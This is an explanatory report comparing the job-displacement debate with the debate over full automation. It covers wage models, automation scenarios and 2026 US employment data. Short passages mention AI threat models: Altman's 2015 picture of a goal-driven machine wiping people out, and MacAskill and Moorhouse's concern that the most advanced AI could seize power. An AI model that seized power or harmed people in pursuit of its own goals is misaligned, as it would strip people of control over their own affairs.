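# Do Job Displacement and Civilisation-Scale Automation Raise the Same Governance Issues?

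## What are the two debates, and when would they raise the same issue?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has led to two debates about automation, the transfer of work from people to machines. The job-displacement debate is about how many workers will lose their jobs to AI, how long they will go without work, and who should support them. The civilisational debate is about a society in which machines do nearly all the work and their owners can add more machines at will. Both debates start from machines doing what people used to do for pay, but they do not necessarily call for the same laws and institutions. A well-known exchange in the United States Senate shows how easily listeners can mistake one concern for the other.

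Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, opened it by calling the displacement of millions of workers perhaps the biggest nightmare. He then quoted Altman's old description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman did not correct this reading and replied that AI would automate some jobs away entirely and that better ones would follow.

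The sentence comes from Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. The post does not mention employment. It describes a machine that pursues its own goal, needs resources that people are using, and wipes people out without ill will towards them. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that Altman had not yet named it. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

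In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone recalls that Twitter users mocked the senator. Whittlestone dates the exchange to July 2023, perhaps confusing it with another hearing of the same subcommittee, which Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) places on 25 July. Whittlestone thinks the mockery was reasonable but asks whether the two threats are as different as they sound.

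### Tasks, jobs and income

Altman told the senators that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was good at "doing tasks, not jobs". Economists of automation make the same distinction. A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a contract or packing a box, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A legal assistant drafts contracts but also chases signatures, answers worried clients and notices when a file is missing. If software takes over the drafting, the firm may keep the assistant for everything else, cut the assistant's hours, or have one assistant do the remaining work of three. The last two outcomes are job displacement, which is the loss of jobs, hours or pay by people whose tasks machines take over.

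Capital means productive assets other than people, such as land, buildings and machinery, and now also chips, data centres, robots and AI models. National income goes partly to people for their work and partly to the owners of capital. The labour share is the fraction paid for work. Suppose a bakery earns 1,000 pounds a day after paying for flour and power, and pays 600 of that in wages. Its labour share is 60 per cent. If the owner buys a machine that shapes the loaves, and earnings rise to 1,200 while wages fall to 480, the labour share drops to 40 per cent.

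The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the US labour share at 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The labour share measures how a country divides its income, and this figure cannot be attributed to AI without separate evidence on the causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that the share had hit a record low before the AI boom had properly begun, and cited the economist Gregory Daco, who holds that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

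### The job-displacement debate

The job displacement debate is about who loses work, for how long, and who pays. The answers depend largely on whether new tasks appear for people as machines take over old ones. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, so what happens to workers depends on which effect is stronger. Applying the model to American industries, they found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened. Together with slower productivity growth, these changes accounted for the slower growth of employment.

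The Senate witnesses disagreed on this same point, though they didn't use these terms. Altman expected people to find new and more ambitious things to do with better tools, as they had in earlier technological revolutions. Christina Montgomery of IBM expected AI to change every job and emphasised training; the company had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus accepted that new professions had always appeared in the past, but said the past was no guarantee, and thought the open question was whether the change would take ten years or a hundred. Altman looked mostly to government to act, and Blumenthal had spoken of skill training and relocation.

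Training and relocation make sense only if workers can find a job afterwards. Most of the job-displacement debate assumes they can, which is reasonable because this has usually been true.

### The civilisational debate

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses three simple models of an economy to explore what would happen if production, research and administration no longer needed people. In each, *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *F* is the rule that turns inputs into output.

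Before industry, output depended on land (*T*) and labour (*L*):

*Y = A F(T, L)*

Land was scarce and people multiplied until they lived at subsistence. In purely economic terms, Korinek writes, one more person was dispensable. The Industrial Revolution put capital (*K*) in the place of land:

*Y = A F(K, L)*

Factories and machines could now multiply faster than people, so labour became the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits everything else. Output in the advanced countries grew about twenty-fold, and wages grew with it. The third description covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek takes to mean AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains, combined with robots that can do any physical work:

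*Y = A F(K, L + M)*

Here *M* stands for machines, meaning AI computing power and robots. The argument depends on the plus sign, which means that a unit of machine work can replace a unit of human work anywhere in the economy. Labour is then scarce only to the extent that machines are, and machines can make more machines. The high standing of human work would then be a feature of the industrial era, which could end.

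More than income is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They are concerned with new weapons, the seizure of power by the most advanced AI or by whoever controls it, and the moral standing of digital beings. Governments would have to decide such matters in quick succession, and many of their decisions would be hard to reverse. Other writers foresee a gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover.

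Even so, the two debates overlap. Korinek lists eight policy challenges for an economy with AGI, including familiar labour policy issues such as income distribution and education, as well as political stability, competition policy and the global governance of AI. This overlap in topics does not establish whether the same policy would work for both.

### Strong scalable automation

The civilisational debate is about what this report calls "strong scalable automation", which is not a standard term in economics or AI research. Automation is strong if it covers nearly all valuable tasks, and scalable if it grows by adding hardware, without training more people.

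A welding robot is scalable but not strong. A car maker that owns one can order a thousand more that work just as well, and welding may almost disappear as a trade. The welders lose a great deal. But the robot cannot drive a van, nurse a patient or manage a warehouse, so the welders can still move into other work, and the extra output may even create more of it.

An engineer who could repair any machine, run any plant and learn a new field in a month would have the versatility that "strong" requires. But if there were only one such engineer, they could work in only one place at a time, and training another would take thirty years. Even a machine with these abilities would not displace most workers if nobody could build a second one, because employers would reserve it for their most valuable problems.

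Workers lose both protections only when the two conditions are met together. Versatile AI leaves them no other trade to move into, and copying it ends the shortage that would have kept employers competing to hire people. Narrow AI, which performs one or a few tasks, can at most meet the condition of scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at about 4 per cent a year. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about ten-fold a year, and that the computing hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the "AI population" grow about 25-fold a year. If 100 human researchers and 100 equally able AI researchers started work on the same day, two years later there would be about 108 humans and 62,500 AI systems. This extrapolates trends that may not last, and it counts only cognitive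 work. Automating physical work, such as turning hospital patients in bed, also requires somebody to build the robots. Korinek expects robots capable of all human work to arrive later than AGI if AGI comes soon, though AGI might then help to design them.

The word "nearly" in the definition of strong also matters, because some human work could outlast AGI. Korinek gives eight reasons why it might. Four are barriers that may fade with time: the time it takes to build and adopt machines, unwritten know-how, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human judge or doctor. The other four are more fundamental. People may want a human therapist, footballer or priest, and a human may have to judge whether AI systems behave as people wish. Korinek thinks that even these niches may shrink. Full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, is the limiting case, and an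 economy could become very strange well before reaching it.

This could happen without a single all-powerful machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future of AI services that each perform a task and together come ever closer to covering all tasks. In Drexler's example, a translation system could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, law and chemistry and still only translate text. The argument for why such services would spread is that if advances in AI let machines take over human tasks bit by bit, machines will take over the tasks of AI research too, and each step will make later steps faster. Researchers in 2019 already used automated search to find better designs for neural networks, although people still had to define what to search through.

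Drexler's picture connects the two debates, because the same process that automates a legal assistant's contract drafting would, if carried far enough, leave an economy with little need for people. Drexler warns that AI services could strengthen bad actors and disrupt economies, but sees little pressure on leaders to hand over strategic decisions, since speed matters less there and people can judge the advice they receive. If so, a society could run out of jobs and still keep control of its machines, which is a reason to treat the debates separately.

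### Three tests for a shared issue

Three tests help determine whether two concerns raise the same governance issue. They are more useful than asking whether both concerns involve AI, because AI can cause problems that need different policies. For example, AI can displace workers and produce faked recordings of politicians, but unemployment insurance only addresses the job losses.

The test of cause is whether the same mechanism produces both harms. The test of remedy is whether the same measure would address both. This is a separate test because harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Cigarettes cause both lung cancer and house fires, for example, but a smoke alarm helps only with fires. The test of reversibility is whether people could undo a mistake equally well in both cases. This affects timing and the burden of proof, because a government can wait for good evidence if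 it can correct its errors, but may have to act on poor evidence if it gets only one attempt.

Job displacement and civilisation-scale automation can be two stages of one problem and still raise different governance issues. Someone who sees a single problem may fairly object to the test of reversibility, since an illness that is mild at first and incurable later is still one illness. But a doctor treats those two stages differently, and what matters for governance is how to respond to each stage.

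In one case, a factory where 500 people pack and label goods closes because an automated plant in another region does the same tasks more cheaply. In the other, this has happened to every employer in the economy and no jobs remain.

Each factory closes for the same reason, which is that a machine does the tasks for less money. In one sense, an economy without jobs is the result of many such closures, and no single one need have looked different from the others. But the hardship of the 500 packers also depends on how far away the next job is, and in an economy without jobs there is no next job. The same mechanism therefore causes more hardship once the alternatives run out.

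The remedies overlap less. The packers need an income for some months, and perhaps a training course or help with moving house. Taxpayers who still have jobs can fund all three. Where nobody has a job, training and moving don't help, because there is no work to train for or move to. Cash still helps, but it can no longer come from taxes on wages. Korinek sees a possible solution, because a small part of a fast-growing output could compensate everyone whose labour had lost its value, but warns that the politics may be hard.

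The cases also differ in how easily mistakes can be corrected. If the ministry sets the packers' benefits too low, it can raise them next year. By then some packers will have lost their homes or will never work again, so the harm to them may be permanent. In the economy without jobs, a parliament could also vote to raise a payment. Bringing back the work would be much harder, since any firm that rehired people would have higher costs than its rivals, and after a generation few people might know how to run the plants. Citizens also couldn't strike for a better settlement. Their chance of correcting a mistake would depend on whether the law still bound the owners of the machines and whether those owners still controlled the machines.

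## What happens to wages as automation goes from partial to complete?

Decades could pass between the closure of one packing plant and an economy without jobs, with machines doing some tasks and people doing the rest. Economists study this period with the task model, in which output combines many tasks. People can do all of the tasks, machines can do a fraction *a* of them, and firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply. Automation is partial when *a* is below 1 and full when *a* reaches 1.

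An increase in *a* affects wages in two opposing ways. Firms can replace scarce workers with plentiful machines, so output grows. This raises demand for the tasks that only people can do, which pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call this the productivity effect. The displacement effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo described, pushes wages down because the same number of workers crowds into fewer tasks, so each additional worker adds less output.

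Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, brings *a* back down and was strong in the twentieth century. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks can protect workers indefinitely. They break work down into very small steps, such as recalling a theory or reading a facial expression, and argue that a new job only combines old steps in a new way. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI models existed. If machines could do every such step, they could do any new job as soon as someone invented it.

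Autor and Thompson disagree, calling the belief in a fixed stock of expertise a fallacy. They argue that new occupations such as web designer and data scientist brought new fields of expertise with them. The historical record supports them, but it covers a period when no machine could learn a newly invented job, so it cannot settle what would happen if one could.

### An illustration with twenty machines

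In this hypothetical example, an economy has 20 machines and one worker, each supplying one unit of work a day. Output requires every task in fixed proportions, like the ingredients in a recipe.

When machines can do half the tasks (*a* = 0.5), the worker does the other half. Each unit of output takes half the worker's day, so the worker can complete two units a day. One machine does the rest of the work and 19 stand idle. The owners of idle machines undercut each other until the rent for a machine falls to zero, so the worker receives all 2 units of output as wages. At *a* = 0.9, each unit takes a tenth of the worker's day, and output and wages are both 10. At *a* = 0.95, both are 20.

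| Fraction of tasks machines can do (*a*) | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.96 | 20 | 21 | 1 | about 5% |
| 0.96 | 200 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

When machines can do 96 per cent of tasks, the worker could cover the human-only tasks for 25 units of output, but producing that much would also take 24 machines, and there are only 20. The worker therefore spends the leftover time on tasks that machines can also do. An employer will pay no more for that time than for a machine's, and because the worker has time to spare, nobody needs to pay more for the human-only tasks either. The worker and the 20 machines each add one unit of output, so output rises slightly, to 21, while the wage falls from 20 to 1 and the labour share drops to one twenty-first, or about 5 per cent.

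Wages fall once *a* passes *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. Here the threshold is 20/21, or about 95.2 per cent. With 200 machines it rises to 99.5 per cent, so at *a* = 0.96 the worker is still scarce and earns 25. Wages thus depend on whether capital builds up fast enough to keep the threshold above *a* as automation advances. Under full automation *a* equals 1, which is above the threshold no matter how much capital there is.

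The example is harsher than most economies would be because it assumes fixed proportions. Korinek and Suh derive the same threshold but let firms substitute some tasks for others, and in their version wages fall gradually before the threshold instead of dropping suddenly at it. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, start to fall at about 83 per cent, and lose some 85 per cent of their value by the threshold of 91 per cent. The worker then earns exactly as much as in an economy with no automation, while output is eleven times as high and ten-elevenths of it goes to the owners of capital.

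### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

To estimate the timing of this process, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. They assume that the limit on what machines can do rises at a steady exponential rate, as chips have improved under Moore's law. The scenarios differ in how many hard tasks there are. The simulated economy starts with 61 per cent of tasks automated and a labour share of 66 per cent, and households invest part of their income in new capital.

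| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never reach the last one | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise almost as fast |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
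| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder tasks remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital builds up |

These simulation results depend on Korinek and Suh's assumptions. The growth rate of 18 per cent a year, for example, follows from the assumption that capital in a fully automated economy produces output worth half its own value each year.

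The speed of automation can matter as much as its end point. Suppose machines can never do some tasks. With the paper's parameter values, faster automation then raises wage growth until machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Beyond that rate wage growth slows, and above 18 per cent a year capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up, so wages collapse even though some tasks still require people.

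Land, minerals and other resources that nobody can produce worsen the outlook for workers. When such a resource accounts for 10 per cent of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Automated research improves the outlook because new technology raises the output of every hour of work, so wages can rise even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to operate but did not model them together, so their paper does not settle the long-run level of wages.

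### Why rising wages are poor evidence of safety

In the illustration, wages rise ten-fold as automation increases from *a* = 0.5 to *a* = 0.95, and the next percentage point of automation erases that gain. Anyone who judged the danger by the wage trend would have felt safest just before the fall. Rising wages are compatible with business as usual, but wages also rise in the early years of the baseline AGI scenario.

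A falling labour share is no better as a warning. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation lowers the share and raises the wage. Using data from the United States and eleven other rich countries, they estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve, and that the decline in the American share accounted for about 16 per cent of the country's real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

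In the illustration's terms, wages in rich countries had not yet reached their peak. The estimates are averages over decades that end in 2021 at the latest, so we can't tell much from them about how far away the peak is now. They also cover only average wages, and they rest on the assumption that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. If the market power of large firms caused it, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall along with the share.

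An average can also hide opposite wage changes in different occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a task model to trace how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages are 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations, and 34 per cent higher in all others, than they would have been without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

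Electricians and builders gain in this scenario because, like the worker with 20 machines, they are still needed in an economy that has more of everything else. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. They attach no probability to any of their scenarios.

Wage gains also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. If investors can build new machines without limit, competition among them holds the return on capital at its usual level, and the benefit of automation goes to workers as higher wages. Before 2030, capital adjusts more slowly, so its owners keep part of the benefit.

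*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds a reason why the work left to people may later be automated. People doing a task produce data that developers can use to improve AI at it. When the economy needs every task, more effort goes to the ones machines do badly. This helps wages at first, but it also produces the data needed to improve AI at those tasks, and in the paper's model long-run wages stagnate.

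### Which workers lose before automation is complete

The analysis so far has treated all workers as alike, apart from the split between cognitive and other occupations. Autor and Thompson show why two people whose jobs lose the same number of tasks can fare very differently. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 per cent and their employment has fallen by 32 per cent, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 per cent and their employment has grown by 175 per cent.

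Wages for accounting clerks and inventory clerks diverged because machines took over different kinds of tasks in each job. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. More people qualified for that work, so competition held wages down.

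To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by how specialised the words used to describe it were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay.

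These findings explain much of what happens while automation is partial, but they also show how little past gains would protect anyone if it became complete. An accounting clerk earns more because few other people can reconcile a difficult set of accounts. If software could do it too, that skill would no longer be scarce, and the clerk would lose the most valuable part of the job. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when workers in their model differ in the hardest task they can do. A shrinking minority earns more and more, while everyone whose skills machines have overtaken earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

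New expertise may also come too late for the workers who need it. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers, and that in the Industrial Revolution five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone, until better programs made the human partner unnecessary. Some of the jobs AI creates could be just as short-lived.

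### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Many economists expect people to keep their jobs even if AI becomes better than they are at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would, so even someone who is worse than AI at every task has a comparative advantage in one of them.

Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reissued 2026) gives an example in which a certain amount of computing power can produce 1,000 dollars of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or 2,000 dollars by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces 200 dollars of value in the same hour. The AI doctor produces five times as much, but using it for the appointment gives up 2,000 dollars of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the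 appointment to the human doctor.

This argument works only if AI is scarce in a way that people are not. Smith points to computing power, which AI needs and people don't, and which is limited at present. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The same page estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Smith replies that cheaper computing doesn't change the argument, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to a lesser task will mean giving up more and more value.

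Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that comparative advantage determines who does which task but argues that it sets no lower limit on pay. In the illustration, the worker is fully employed at *a* = 0.96 but earns a twentieth of the former wage.

Barnett's own argument is about resources that nobody can produce. If AI can replace any worker, deploying it amounts to a huge increase in the supply of labour, and each additional worker then has less land and energy to work with. If land receives 10 per cent of income, for example, and labour and capital both grow a thousand-fold, wages would halve without new technology.

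Technology would only have to double productivity to make up for this, and Barnett finds it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AGI. But invention must slow eventually, because growth of 1 per cent a year over 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once it slows, nothing would offset the scarcity of land and energy. In an economy of people, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks. If machines can replace workers, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of food.

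Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These estimates cover only wages, and people could also live on dividends or public support.

Smith concedes much of this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and people still got rid of them once the urban land and human care that horses needed had more profitable uses. So the disagreement is mostly about what will limit AI's growth. If the limit is the cost of chip factories, which has doubled about every four years, more AI takes little away from people. If it is energy or land, the owners of AI could outbid people for fuel and food. Smith now reads the essay as a case for some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use.

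### Pay and the labour share after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if AGI existed and computing power grew without end. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to replicate any human work with a finite amount of computing power, though doing so may be too expensive to be worthwhile. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

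In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did some bottleneck task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and growth would stall, so it is worth putting computing power into that task as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, does not require both trading partners to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

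Wages then have a ceiling. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce 50 dollars of output, the bookkeeper earns at most 50 dollars an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Workers in supplementary tasks that firms leave to people earn less than their ceiling, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above it. In Restrepo's model, most jobs may turn out not to be important enough to automate, which Fortune (2026) reported as reassuring, but the people who keep such jobs do not share in growth.

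In Smith's account, the value of computing power rises without limit, and human pay can rise with it. In Restrepo's basic model, however, each additional unit of computing power is worth a little less than the one before until its value levels off, and wages level off too. Wages can still rise if AI also speeds up science, because better technology makes both computing power and the human work it could replace more productive.

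The labour share goes to zero in either version. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that total computing power could one day reach 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would together perform at most about 10<sup>28</sup>, a tiny fraction of that total.

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The main limitation is that "before" means an economy with no computing power at all. The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, since otherwise the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy.

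Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, object that workers today are not starting from zero automation, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from moving from partial to full automation. The illustration shows how both claims can be true. The worker earns 1 with no automation, 20 at *a* = 0.95 and 1 again at full automation, so full automation leaves the worker no worse off than no automation would, but much worse off than at *a* = 0.95.

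Whether there is such a cliff depends on what holds automation back. In the illustration, machines stand idle because nobody knows how to use them for the remaining tasks, which keeps the worker's wage high. Restrepo finds that when know-how is the constraint, wages for a skill drop suddenly on the day its last task becomes automatable. When computing power is the constraint, firms know how to automate but must wait until they can afford to. Total wages then rise throughout, and no skill's wage falls suddenly.

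Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of know-how to delay the automation of some tasks and cost to delay the automation of others. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in cost is much faster, but it comes from tests in mathematics, science and games. Installing a system in a workplace involves other costs.

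### Work that people want from people

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power can replace everything people pay for. Spectators value sport for its human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much computing power would equal an athlete. Restrepo thinks the sheer quantity of computing power may make up for a missing human touch. Few people, for example, would deny a sick child a far better diagnosis just because no human doctor had made it.

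Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them could keep labour scarce and wages growing even if machines were able to do everything, but they would also limit output. In the illustration, if people insisted on human work for a tenth of all tasks in fixed proportion to the rest, *a* would stop at 0.9, and the wage and output would both stay at 10 however many machines there were. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario to maximise wage growth. Wages rise instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all of the output it could have produced.

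If the economy can grow without more human work, a shortage of workers no longer slows growth or pushes wages up. The cost of machines would not cap athletes' pay, since no machine could replace them. The number of people who could make a living from such work would depend on what share of their income machine owners chose to spend on it.

### What makes full automation a continuation or a break

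If there were always some tasks, old or new, that machines couldn't do, and capital accumulated fast enough to keep workers scarce, then automation would remain ordinary job displacement even as the automated share of tasks approached, but never reached, 100 per cent. Some workers would still lose jobs and expertise, sometimes with serious harm, but the remaining human work would keep rising in value. Large and lasting demand for work done by people would have much the same effect even if machines could do every task.

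Wages would be set differently if machines could do every task, including new ones as soon as they appeared, and if their owners could keep adding more of them. Human work would then be worth what it costs to replace it with a machine. Training would not change this, because the cost of a machine would set the wage for every task. Nor would higher saving, since extra capital helps workers only while there are tasks that capital cannot do.

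Wages can also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than capital builds up. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation, wages recover after some years, so workers would need support for longer than in an ordinary recession but could expect their labour to become scarce again. Under Restrepo's assumptions, labour's share of output could become negligible even if workers earned as much as they ever did.

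## What does the labour market of 2026 show?

American payroll data up to June 2026 show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI, but they do show employers hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI does well. In the task model, an economy in the early stages of automation would look much like this. An economy only a few years from full automation might look similar, because wages in the model can rise until shortly before they collapse. Much of the detailed evidence is American. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of the change AI has caused.

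### Office jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on AI and office careers. The report projects white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019 and compares the projection with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if the earlier trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

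The researchers attribute the shortfall of 1.5 million workers to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This affects people at the start of their careers most. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the broader economy. The drop is modest. If 40 in every 100 advertisements were normally for entry-level posts, there would now be 37 to 39.

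The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The timing also raises some doubt, because April 2023 was only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is early for AI to have replaced much office work. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the base period used for the projection. RAISE US has a stake in the subject, too. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than 500 million dollars to spend on education and training, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation.

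### Young workers in exposed occupations

Comparing groups of workers over the same period requires no projection. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), makes such a comparison using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could automate an occupation's tasks.

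Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups has therefore fallen by 19 per cent relative to the other three, compared with 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the change barely affects the totals. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

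Reduced hiring accounts for the gap here too. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job since 2022, and this is at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

The best evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on which tasks users bring to Claude and whether they hand those tasks over or work on them with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly work with the model. Workers over 40 gained slightly in the second group of occupations. One possible reason is that new graduates mostly offer knowledge from textbooks and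 written procedures, which AI can replace more easily than knowledge gained from practice.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Without any adjustment, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference falls to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. This last estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference could be zero. But if AI itself hurt graduates, adjusting for their share removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against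 education as the full explanation.

Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, and the gap since then has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. National surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. AI could account for a little of the gap or most of it, but none of the rival explanations predicts that the losses would depend on how people use AI.

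### Studies that find little effect

Several other researchers have found no widespread job losses across exposed occupations, which agrees with the ADP totals. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (June 2026) describes two studies with contrasting results. Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs. Tucker found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release, although part of that decline may have begun earlier.

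The gains that Johnston and Makridis found may have causes other than AI, since sectors that suit AI, such as software and finance, may have been growing anyway. Their data also end before the most capable models were released. And a sector can gain jobs overall while hiring fewer beginners, so their result does not contradict the ADP findings.

Surveys of workers also find little displacement. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why an employer let them go. More importantly, Dixon asked about losing a job. A graduate whom nobody hired would answer no, so the poll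 would miss the effect that the payroll data show.

*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report which concluded that AI is not the primary or sole cause of graduate unemployment. That conclusion still allows for AI as one of several causes, which is also the most the ADP evidence can establish at present.

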